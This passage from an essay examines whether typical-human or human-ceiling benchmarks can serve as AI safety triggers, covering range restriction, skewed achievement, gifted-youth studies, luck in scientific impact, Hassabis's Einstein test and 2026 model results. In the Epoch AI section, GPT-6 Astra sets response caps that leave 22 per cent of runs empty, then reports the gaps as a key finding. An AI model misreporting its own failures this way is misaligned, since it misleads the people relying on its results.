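Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that the data do show restriction. About 88 per cent of the ability studies behind the new figure used a test battery from the US Employment Service, whose manual reports the SD of every sample. Hunter had found that these SDs were typically about 0.67 of the SD in the working population. Ones and Viswesvaran's preferred estimates, which correct for restriction and for unreliable performance ratings, run from 0.39 for unskilled jobs to 0.74 for professional and managerial ones. The uncorrected correlations are 0.13 and 0.32, so the corrections account for more than half of each estimate.

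Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, put the average ratio for ability tests at about 0.70 and see no compelling evidence that it differs between predictive and concurrent studies. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, cite an older review in which the two designs gave almost the same uncorrected correlations, 0.23 and 0.21. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they favour correction whenever the necessary information is available, and that the settings their critics describe are uncommon.

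The correction depends heavily on the ratio chosen for the SD among employees to the SD among applicants. Thorndike's formula raises a correlation of 0.31 to only 0.34 if the ratio is 0.90, but to 0.44 if it is 0.67.

Newer data have lowered the estimate further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. But it corrected only the predictive studies for range restriction, so critics of Sackett's approach are unlikely to accept the figure.

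In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that applicant pools had become more uniform in ability as education rose. Employers who require a degree have in effect done much of their selecting before anyone applies. In about three-quarters of cases, applicants and employees now differ so little in their range of ability that correcting for range restriction changes little. Corrected correlations explained up to 42.3 per cent of the variance in the past and explain as little as 2.6 per cent today. They could have fallen that much without ability becoming any less useful in the work itself.

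The correlation between ability and job performance also depends on how performance is measured. Most of the studies rely on supervisors' ratings. Using older data, Cucina and Hayes calculated an average correlation of 0.27 for such ratings but 0.49 for hands-on tests of the work, before any correction for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues had already cautioned that a hands-on test shows what people can do while someone watches, not what they do every day. Cucina and Hayes doubt this, because researchers often tell participants that the results are only for research, which may make them try less hard.

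The argument continued in September 2025, when several of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which supports using the tests in hiring and admissions. The same month, a study of medical students, *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance*, treated correction for range restriction as recommended practice and used a version that accounts for selection on school grades and test scores together. Cucina, Byle and Burtnick (2026), in *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades*, note that far less research has compared general ability with specific abilities as predictors of academic performance than as predictors of job and training performance.

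Much of the disagreement is over which population to correct to. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, a sceptical review, calls this the main problem with such corrections and says the right population is everyone who applied for the job. That is right for an employer, who can hire only from among the applicants. But an AI system can have any level of ability, including levels at which no person would apply, so a safety threshold should take into account how much difference ability makes across the whole range, and how well a system can do a task when someone is trying to get the most out of it. The figure of 0.22 is of very little use to a rule-maker for this purpose. The larger estimates, based on the whole working population and on hands-on tests, come closer to what is needed, though they also rely more on the straight-line assumption.

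### Top scorers and top achievers

Even in an unselected population, the person with the highest test score is rarely the person who achieves most. For example, Lewis notes that the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves are not the best players of their time, and that the richest people tend to be clever but are not the cleverest.

One possible reason is that too much of a useful trait can do harm, as when extreme height makes a basketball player less agile. Lewis suspects that such trade-offs are common but shows that the pattern can arise without them. If two measures correlate at 0.5 and both follow a normal curve, people who are 4 SD above the mean on one are on average only 2 SD above it on the other. (Lewis calls the 0.5 an R-square, which is the square of a correlation, but the calculation is correct only if 0.5 is the correlation itself.) Individuals vary around that average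 with an SD of about 0.87, so only about one in a hundred of these people also reaches 4 SD on the second measure.

Lewis explains this with an imaginary world in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. Suppose ten people are 4 SD above average in intelligence and 500 are 3 SD above. The most conscientious of the ten will be about 1.5 SD above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5, while the most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 SD above, for a total of 6. The richest person is likely to come from the larger, slightly less intelligent group because it offers more chances of an exceptional combination.

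The imperfect correlation between test scores and achievement damages the human-ceiling benchmark far more than the typical-human one. If the correlation is 0.5, the top scorer in a sample of 1,000 people has only about a 4 per cent chance of also being the top achiever. Assessors who recruited the highest scorers to represent the best virologists would almost certainly miss the best one and set the ceiling too low. The problem disappears at the median, because people with a median test score are on average at the median of achievement, whatever the correlation.

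### Small gains and large jumps in expert percentiles

Companies and researchers often compare AI with graduates or experts, whose abilities cover a narrow range. Suppose the experts in a field are exactly the top 2 per cent of adults in some ability.

| Place among the experts | Distance above the median adult (SD) |
|---|---|
| Weakest expert | 2.05 |
| Median | 2.33 |
| 90th percentile | 2.88 |
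| 99th percentile | 3.54 |

A system that matches the weakest expert needs to gain only 0.27 SD, or about 4 points on the IQ scale, to overtake half of the experts. The same gain would move a system that matches the median adult from the 50th percentile of all adults to the 61st. If an assessor reported only expert percentiles, a system's score would stay at zero while it climbed from the adult median to 2 SD above it, then jump to the 50th percentile over the next 0.27 SD. The levels in "Levels of AGI" behave this way in any field where few adults have the skill.

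Measurement error makes the problem worse. A test's reliability is the share of variance in its scores that reflects real differences between people. A test with a reliability of 0.9 among all adults has a reliability of only about 0.5 among the top 2 per cent, because the real differences shrink while the error stays the same. About half of the variance in the experts' scores would then be noise, and a system might score above or below the median expert by luck.

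Range restriction is a bigger problem for the typical-human benchmark than for the human ceiling if the stated population is a group of experts, because the median lies where the experts are most tightly packed. They are more spread out near the top, where going from the 90th to the 99th percentile takes 0.66 SD, more than twice the distance from the bottom of the group to the middle. A small gain near the ceiling therefore overtakes few people. Using the median of all adults avoids the problem, but for a rare skill that median may require almost no ability.

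Graduates are a broader group, but the makeup of that group changes over time. If graduates were simply the most able 10 per cent of adults, the median graduate would be 1.6 SD above the median adult, compared with 0.8 SD if they were the most able 40 per cent. Universities select much less strictly by ability than this, but a threshold that refers to someone with a science degree can still shift as more people earn one.

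### Ability among experts

Psychologists have long warned against judging a selection test by how well it ranks the people it selected. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called this a "time-honoured fallacy", and describes how researchers still commit it when they conclude that school grades are of little use for choosing medical students. It is easy to make the same mistake about experts. Even if intelligence tests barely distinguished good virologists from average ones, a person of ordinary intelligence might still be unable to do virology, and a far more intelligent system might still do it better.

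Experts pose a further problem because their field has usually selected them for results. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) shows with simulations that selecting on the outcome restricts the range just as selecting on the predictor does. For the top 2 per cent in achievement, a population correlation of 0.50 again falls to 0.19. But selecting on the outcome also flattens the slope of the prediction line. Within the group, one more SD of ability goes with only 0.07 SD more achievement, instead of 0.5, because anyone who got in with less ability must have had more of something else that raises achievement. A researcher who used the slope instead of the correlation would therefore still be misled.

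This error matters more for the human-ceiling benchmark, which depends on how ordinary experts differ from the best human. A rule-maker who saw evidence only from experts could conclude that a system at the ceiling is hardly more capable of harm than one at the level of a median expert. With a true slope of 0.5, a system 4 SD above the median expert in ability would be 2 SD above in achievement, assuming the relationship stays linear that far and holds for machines. Nobody knows whether either assumption is true. Studies that follow mathematically gifted children into adulthood provide better evidence, because they use tests hard enough to separate people at the top. The typical-human benchmark doesn't need this evidence, since researchers can study people on both sides of the median.

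### Correlations among frontier models

Tests of dangerous skills are often expensive, so a regulator might want to use an ordinary benchmark as a warning sign instead. Checking whether this works requires calculating how closely models' benchmark scores correlate with their dangerous skills, and the result depends on which models are included.

Suppose the correlation between benchmark scores and the danger is 0.90 across all the models of the past several years, weak and strong. Frontier models have much more similar scores. If the SD of their scores is a third of the full set's, the correlation among them is about 0.57, and if it is a fifth, about 0.38. There are also few frontier models. With ten models and a correlation of 0.57, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.88, so an analyst could easily report that the benchmark had no significant relation to the danger.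 Range restriction may also partly explain Krakauer's finding that a single factor explained less of the variance among recent models, if the scores of the four later models were closer together.

The low correlation still correctly describes how poorly the benchmark distinguishes the more dangerous of two frontier models. For a trigger, it usually matters more whether a higher score brings a model closer to causing harm, and the full range of models is more informative about that. Because the full range includes models from many years, an analyst should also adjust for release date, as Krakauer did, and report the correlation at the frontier separately.

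An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, but an AI laboratory can usually run the dangerous-skill test on older and smaller models. Doing so costs little and raises none of the ethical objections to admitting unqualified students. It largely corrects for range restriction at the typical-human benchmark, since there are models both above and below it. It helps the human-ceiling benchmark much less in fields where no model has reached the ceiling. There, a regulator would have to extend the line beyond the strongest model, and Thorndike's formula cannot show whether the relationship stays linear.

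## How exceptional achievement is distributed

The gap between an ordinary expert and the best human looks modest on a test but enormous in a list of achievements, partly because of how psychologists build tests. IQ test publishers usually rank a reference sample and give each rank the score it would have on a normal curve, so the scores form a bell curve however the underlying ability is distributed. The scale also has no true zero, so although a scientist with 150 papers has published one and a half times as many as a scientist with 100, a person with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100.

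Counts of achievements are usually very skewed, with most people near the bottom and a long tail of high values. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one. For every 100 authors with a single paper, there would be about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. This rule, known as Lotka's law, can't hold for the most prolific authors, because the top author in a group of a million would then have about 600,000 papers.

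*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) has the largest collection of such data, with 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For researchers, it counted papers published over nine and a half years in five leading journals in each of 54 fields. In a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is more than 3 SD above the mean. The three groups below each had about 13 times as many people beyond that point.

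| Group | People | Achievement about 3 SD above the mean | Number expected from a normal curve | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural researchers | 25,006 | 10 or more papers | 35 | 460 |
| Grammy nominees | 3,313 | More than 10 nominations | 5 | 64 |
| Members of the US House of Representatives | 8,976 | More than 13 terms | 13 | 173 |

O'Boyle and Aguinis found that a power law, the family of curves that includes Lotka's, fitted better than a normal curve in all 54 research fields, all 42 groups of entertainers and 31 of the 42 groups of politicians. But the normal curve was a weak comparison, because most of the researchers had only one or two papers and none had fewer than one. They did not compare the power law with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a normal curve. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on processes with many steps, notes that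 log-normals sometimes fit such data better. The two can look alike over most of the data, but a log-normal tail eventually falls off faster, so they give very different estimates for the best of 8 billion people.

### Shockley's eight factors

If output depends on several factors multiplied together, it should follow a log-normal distribution. The physicist William Shockley proposed this explanation in 1957 after collecting publication counts from Bell Laboratories and other research centres. Zener (1968) describes a typical distribution from that work, in which more than a third of the staff had published nothing in four years and a very small fraction had written a large share of the papers.

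According to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's account of the 1957 paper, Shockley treated publication as a series of hurdles. A researcher has to:

1. think of a good problem;
2. be able to work on it;
3. recognise a worthwhile result;
4. decide when to stop and write up;
5. write adequately;
6. profit from criticism;
7. have the determination to submit the paper;
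8. persist with any changes the journal wants.

If *p*₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, *p*₂ the second, and so on, the rate of publication is proportional to *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈. Someone who is 50 per cent better than average on all eight factors produces about 26 times (1.5⁸) as much as the average researcher. The logarithm of this product is the sum of eight logarithms, and sums of many separate quantities tend towards a bell curve, so output is roughly log-normal.

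Correlations between the factors make the tail much longer. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation above the median on any factor is 22 per cent better at it than the median researcher. If the eight factors are unrelated, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of output publishes about 6 times as much as the median one. If every pair correlates at 0.5, as broad mental abilities roughly do, they publish about 41 times as much.

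By the same arithmetic, failing at one step cancels out skill at the others. A researcher who is brilliant at seven steps but never submits anything publishes nothing. Readers of the ecologist's account pointed out that a colleague can supply the missing skill. An AI system that was far better than people at seven steps and useless at the eighth would also produce nothing alone, but it might produce a great deal with an ordinary person who could do the eighth. A threshold that required human-level performance at every step would overlook what the two could produce together.

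A rival to Shockley's explanation is the *Matthew effect*, the tendency of success to bring further success regardless of skill. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, cite evidence that applicants who narrowly won a research grant later received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly lost. Citations could therefore have a long tail even if scientific ability did not, as 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) observes. *Talent vs Luck* (2018) simulates 40-year careers in which talent is normally distributed and lucky or unlucky events multiply people's success up or down. Chance plays a fundamental part in who reaches the top. Because the multiplicative rule is an assumption, the simulation shows that luck could produce the skew in success, but not how much of the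 real skew comes from luck.

### Whether the measure creates the tail

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied to O'Boyle and Aguinis that the choice of measure often creates the skew. They argued that a measure can show the true distribution only if it meets seven conditions. It must reflect people's behaviour, combine several behaviours, include the full range of both performers and performance, cover a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and not be distorted by people's motives. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, they showed that a measure that failed one or more of these conditions could give a very skewed distribution. Measures that came closer to meeting them fitted a normal curve better.

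The count of journal papers fails some of these conditions because it leaves out every researcher who published nothing in the chosen journals and gives no credit for good work that appeared elsewhere. However, the measures that produce bell curves can be just as artificial. O'Boyle and Aguinis excluded supervisors' ratings because employers often tell supervisors to follow a bell curve, or adjust the ratings afterwards to fit one. They trace the practice back to at least 1953.

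Both descriptions can be true of the same people if job skills are normally distributed and the results are skewed. An assessor might find an AI system slightly better than an expert when testing each step of a task separately, but many times better when counting finished products. For a trigger meant to prevent harm, the finished product usually matters more, so scores on the steps could understate how far the system exceeds an ordinary expert.

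### Differences within the top 1 per cent

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) provides the best evidence on whether intelligence keeps mattering for achievement above some level, such as an IQ of 120. A popular view is that it doesn't, and that effort or creativity decides the rest. If that were true, a system could pass the brightest humans on every test without becoming much more capable of great achievements. Julian Stanley started SMPY at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) describe it as a planned 50-year study with five cohorts and more than 6,000 participants. Most entered it in seventh or eighth grade, after scoring in the top few per cent on standardised tests at school.

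They then took the SAT, an American university admissions test, by the age of 13. The design depended on using a test intended for much older students. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) point out in *Intellectual Precocity* that nearly all these children would have reached the top of the scale if they had taken the test at 17 or 18, which would have hidden the differences between them. They estimate that more than a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1 per cent.

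Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent, into quarters by their SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter did considerably better than the bottom quarter on uncommon achievements: doctorates, scientific or literary publications, patents and incomes in the top 5 per cent. The bottom quarter still did much better than the general population. Similar differences remained when researchers allowed for the participants' level of education and the quality of their universities. Because the tests came decades before the achievements, success could not have caused the high scores. This is strong evidence against a threshold above which higher scores stop predicting achievement, at least in the range the study covers.

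The advantage still leaves most of the outcome undetermined. Lubinski and Benbow also report on two groups of people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, 320 from SMPY and 259 from a programme at Duke University. In the SMPY group, 44 per cent earned a doctorate and 15 per cent a patent, compared with under 2 per cent and about 1 per cent of the general population. At research-intensive universities, 7.5 per cent of the SMPY group and 4.3 per cent of the Duke group had earned tenure. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, found that 4.1 per cent of two SMPY cohorts chosen from the top 1 in 100 had earned tenure at a major research university. Those cohorts had been working for about ten years longer, so the comparison understates the higher scorers' advantage, but the difference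 in tenure rates is still far smaller than the hundredfold difference in how rare their scores were.

The kind of ability mattered as well as the level. Some children in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematics were only around the top 1 per cent for verbal reasoning, and they tended to make their careers where they were strongest. In one group of 563 participants, 160 had published refereed work or obtained a patent by age 48. Mathematical and verbal scores from age 13 explained 10.5 per cent of the variance in which of four kinds of work they had produced, and adding a spatial ability test raised this to 18 per cent.

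Earning a patent or a tenured post is far below the highest achievement in a field. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) supports the claim that more ability helps up to about the top 1 in 10,000, but the top person in a large field may be thousands of times rarer than that.

### Prodigies and adult champions

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, leading chess players and renowned composers. It reports that top young performers and top adults in a field were nearly 90 per cent different people. This was true of international athletes, the world's top ten under-14 and adult chess players, and top school and university students. Assessors who looked for the human ceiling only among former prodigies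 would therefore miss most of the top adults.

The overlap figure is lower than the share of top adults who had been junior stars, because Güllich and colleagues divide the number of people in both groups by the number in either. Of athletes who compete internationally as juniors, 18 per cent do so again as adults, and 28 per cent of international adults had been international juniors. In a population with 100 international juniors, 18 would reach the adult level, where 46 others would join them. The two groups would then contain 146 people in total, giving an overlap of 18/146, or about 12 per cent.

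Comparing groups of different sizes makes the overlap look even smaller. Güllich and colleagues report that children in the top 1 per cent for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5 per cent for salary are 99 per cent different people. Even if all of those children had become top earners, the groups would still have been 80 per cent different, because the salary group is five times as large.

Early success is still a very good predictor of adult success in the whole population. The odds of reaching an international championship as an adult are about 49 times as high for junior international athletes as for other young athletes. Most adult stars still come from the latter group because it contains more than 99 per cent of all young athletes.

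Güllich and colleagues claim that, among people who reach the top, those with the best adult performance tended to do worse when young. Early in their careers, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had lower citation rankings than 1,595 nominees who never won. In a comparison of only 24 chess players, those who reached the world's top three peaked 48 rating points above those whose best rank was fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points below them at age 14. The best adult performers had also spent more time on other sports or disciplines. Güllich and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that this variety helps people find a field that suits them or learn better later.

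Others think the reversal comes from studying only people who succeeded. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes Michel Nivard's objection that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the relation. Güllich and colleagues had argued that range restriction could not explain a negative correlation. That would be true if people were selected only on their adult performance and both measures followed a normal curve, because a positive correlation would then shrink without changing sign.

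The sign of the correlation can change if early performance also helps people get into the sample. Suppose early and adult performance correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, and a researcher studies the top 2 per cent on the two combined. Within that group, the correlation is about −0.5, because anyone who got in despite weak early performance must have performed exceptionally well as an adult. Something similar could have happened with the Nobel nominees if a famous early paper can earn a nomination for someone whose later work is less impressive. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics in which such patterns depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly researchers defined the elite. This selection effect makes the advice to delay specialising doubtful, at least as a route to world-class performance.

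Whatever explains the reversal, most adult stars were not junior stars, so assessors who tested only former prodigies would miss most of the people they were looking for.

### Luck and the timing of great work

Even the same scientist's papers vary enormously in importance. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied the careers of 2,887 physicists, along with scientists in other fields, and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. It found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between, a pattern it calls the *random-impact rule*. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work after Yale forced him to retire. Scientists tend to have their greatest success early or in mid-career mainly because they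 publish more papers then.

The rule does not mean that all scientists are equally likely to write an important paper. Sinatra and colleagues tried a model in which everyone's papers drew their impact from the same pool, and it didn't fit the data. Papers with very high impact came from scientists whose other papers also did well. They therefore proposed the *Q model*, in which

impact = *Q* × *p*.

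Each scientist has a constant *Q*, and each paper has a potential *p*, drawn at random from the same distribution for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of *p* is 0.93 and the variance of *Q* is 0.21, so *Q* explains 0.21/(0.93 + 0.21), or about 18 per cent, of the variance in the impact of a single paper. A scientist one SD above the average in *Q* gets about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, while a paper one SD above the average in *p* gets about 2.6 times as many.

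Luck matters less to a scientist's best paper than to a single paper, because each scientist has several chances to get lucky. If every scientist wrote about 28 papers, the median in the model, *Q* would explain a little under half of the variance in the impact of their best papers. That leaves a large role for *p*, but calling it "luck" is slightly misleading because it includes everything that varies from one paper to another, such as a good choice of topic or co-author.

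Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, confirmed the random-impact rule for film, music and books, and noted that a single hit isn't enough to give a person a high *Q*. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a person's two or three best works tend to come close together, even though the timing of the best one is random. Ibrahim and Zaki tested the rule on open-source software developers, measuring impact by how many other packages came to depend on each person's work. The timing of a developer's highest-impact work was again close to random, with a small lean towards early career.

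Whether *Q* measures ability is much less certain. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect a scientist's education or institution, which would leave their equations unchanged. Ibrahim and Zaki call the stable factor in their data "positional advantage", which includes skill, visibility and a person's place on the platform. In their main analysis, it accounted for only about a fifth of the persistence in a person's impact, and the rest behaved like temporary momentum.

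*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) goes further and argues that success in science could be completely random. Studies of repeated misprints suggest that authors copy about 80 per cent of their citations from other papers' reference lists, so a paper that gets a few early citations can gather many more without anyone judging its quality. This is a good reason to distrust citations as a measure of merit, but it is hard to believe that pure chance decides who does important science. The children in SMPY took their tests decades before they had published anything, yet their scores predicted who would publish and who would obtain patents.

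### What a record contains

A record achievement is therefore a poor measure of what a human brain can do. It reflects the ability of the person who set it, but also years of work, luck, the tools of the time and earlier people's knowledge. Those tools and that knowledge raise the record above what an unaided brain could reach. At the same time, many people with equal or greater ability never had the schooling, time or luck to set a record.

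Selection adds another distortion, which would make the human-ceiling benchmark stricter than it appears. A record holder is likely to have been both unusually able and unusually lucky, so a machine with the same ability and the same number of attempts would usually fall short of the record.

But a machine may have far more attempts. Suppose a system has only the median scientist's *Q* but writes 10,000 papers. If the Q model still holds at that volume, the system's best paper should have about six times the impact of the median scientist's best. To match it, a human who writes 28 papers would need a *Q* that only about one scientist in 20,000 has. Sinatra and colleagues found that publishing more does little to raise a person's chance of writing a very important paper, but people differ far less in output than a person and a machine could. The model probably exaggerates the benefit, since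 somebody has to check the papers and find the good one. Still, a system of ordinary ability could get some way towards a record by making many attempts, so a threshold based on records has to state how many attempts the system may make and who picks out the successes.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis's proposed "Einstein test" removes some of these confusions. The Asia Business Daily reports that he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could independently make a breakthrough like general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Another version stops the training material at 1901 and targets special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time. According to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he had asked a similar question about games, which was whether a system that can play Go at the level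 of a world champion could also have invented it.

The cutoff date is meant to give the system roughly the knowledge Einstein could have drawn on and to keep it from repeating an answer it has read. The test would then measure whether a system can form a new and correct hypothesis about nature from the evidence of a particular time, which is a different skill from solving a problem someone else has stated. AI systems have proved famous conjectures, but heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis does not consider that enough and wants a system that comes up with groundbreaking conjectures itself.

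A fair version would be hard to run. Much less text exists from before 1901 than developers use to train a modern model, so the system might fail only because it had too little training text. Digital copies of old books often include modern introductions, notes and catalogue entries, and a few sentences about Einstein could spoil the result. The assessors also know the answer and could easily give it away by asking about the speed of light or the orbit of Mercury. If they let the system propose thousands of theories, they would have to make it choose one, since recognising the right idea is part of the achievement.

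The choice of cutoff date also changes the difficulty. By 1901 Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré were already working on ideas that became part of special relativity, so the system might not have to develop the whole theory by itself. A cutoff of 1911 would give it special relativity and Einstein's 1907 insight that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, his starting point for general relativity. After 1907, Einstein needed eight more years, and help with the mathematics from his friend Marcel Grossmann, to finish the theory.

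The test also rests on one case, chosen because it was a spectacular success. If Einstein's career could be run again from 1901, nobody knows how often he would find relativity. If a system had a one in ten chance of finding it, assessors would need 29 independent trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Even then, success would not establish that the system had reached the composite ceiling, because discovering relativity does not require Mozart's musical ability. Assessors could reduce the problem by using many discoveries from different fields, but each would need its own cutoff date, and they would have to train a new model for almost every date.

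The most serious problem with using this test as a safety trigger is that it tests the wrong system. A company cannot remove a century of physics from a model trained on today's internet, so it would have to train a second model on old texts. The second model's success or failure would be evidence about the company's training methods, but little evidence about whether the model awaiting release could help someone make a weapon.

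A defender of the human-ceiling benchmark could accept all this and reply that achievements matter because they change the world. Heise online reports that Hassabis sees a benefit to humanity from AGI only when it helps us make new breakthroughs. A vaccine saves lives whether its inventor was brilliant or lucky, and a new pathogen kills people in either case. This is a good reason to consider what AI systems produce as well as their test scores. It is a weaker reason to set a safety trigger at the level of the greatest achievements in history, because a system could do great damage without equalling any of them. People also tend to recognise great achievements late. Astronomers first confirmed general relativity's prediction about the bending of starlight in 1919, four years after Einstein finished the theory.

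## Where AI systems stand on each benchmark and how fast they move between them

A computer can check any proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so people can recognise a great achievement in mathematics almost at once. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean code than people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

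Alpöge worked on the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting from a simpler version of the problem, and says Claude supplied a key idea near the end. A mathematician working with Claude therefore did what no human had done in 167 years. This is very strong evidence of uplift, but weaker evidence that Claude could replace the mathematician.

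The proof also lacks the explanation that good mathematicians normally provide. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". AI has helped to pass the human ceiling in mathematics if that means proving the hardest theorems, but not if it also means explaining why they are true, which an ordinary lecturer still does better than this proof.

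In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) traces it to work by Yang and Mills in 1954. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in November, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan Kagan-Kans, 2026).

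A committee of five experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether the theorem it proves is the one announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

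### Easy questions, answered consistently

The best models still get some questions wrong that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, in 136 families of four closely related versions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. By that standard, the same five models passed 86 per cent of the families on average.

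This rule turns small differences in accuracy into large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when it had to be consistent.

Even so, the best models do at least as well as a typical person. For each family, four people tried one of the questions, and they were right 90.8 per cent of the time, less often than any of the five best models. The models did better even though the selection of questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that had made at least one of an earlier group of models fail, and kept a family only if at least three of the four people had answered correctly.

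The researchers did not test whether people answered consistently. A person who was right 90.8 per cent of the time and made errors independently would pass only 21 per cent of the families (0.908^16). If they always gave the same answer to the same question, they would pass 68 per cent (0.908^4). If their errors were concentrated in a few families, the figure could be as high as 91 per cent, still slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92 per cent.

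Different kinds of question are hard for people and for models. People scored lowest on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76 per cent) and highest on pictures (84 per cent), while models scored highest on mathematics (98 per cent) and lowest on pictures (83 per cent). People and models answered different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). Logical deduction was hardest for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

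About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, and more reasoning did little to prevent this. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of mathematical families it passed by 42 percentage points, but the share of visual families by only 3 points.

The exam resembles the second stage of Legg's test for minimal AGI, in which a team searches for a task that people can typically do and the system cannot. Whether Kelly and colleagues found such a task depends on what "cannot" means. All 18 models fail if a single wrong answer counts, but the 12 best almost never fail if a model has to be wrong every time, since they can get at least one answer right in more than 99 per cent of the families. A typical-human trigger therefore has to specify how often a system must succeed, and assessors should hold people to the same rule.

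### Work at Epoch AI

In October 2026 Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared six models with its own staff on 11 tasks from its work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. A human employee would have to meet them all, so Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

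Some of the failures came from poor judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped response length so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

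*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent, even though their scores on Epoch's index are roughly equal. A regulator using only the index would have treated them as equally capable.

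Epoch's employees are skilled specialists, and most adults would fail these tasks too. The results therefore show that the models perform worse than a competent professional, but not that they perform worse than a typical person.

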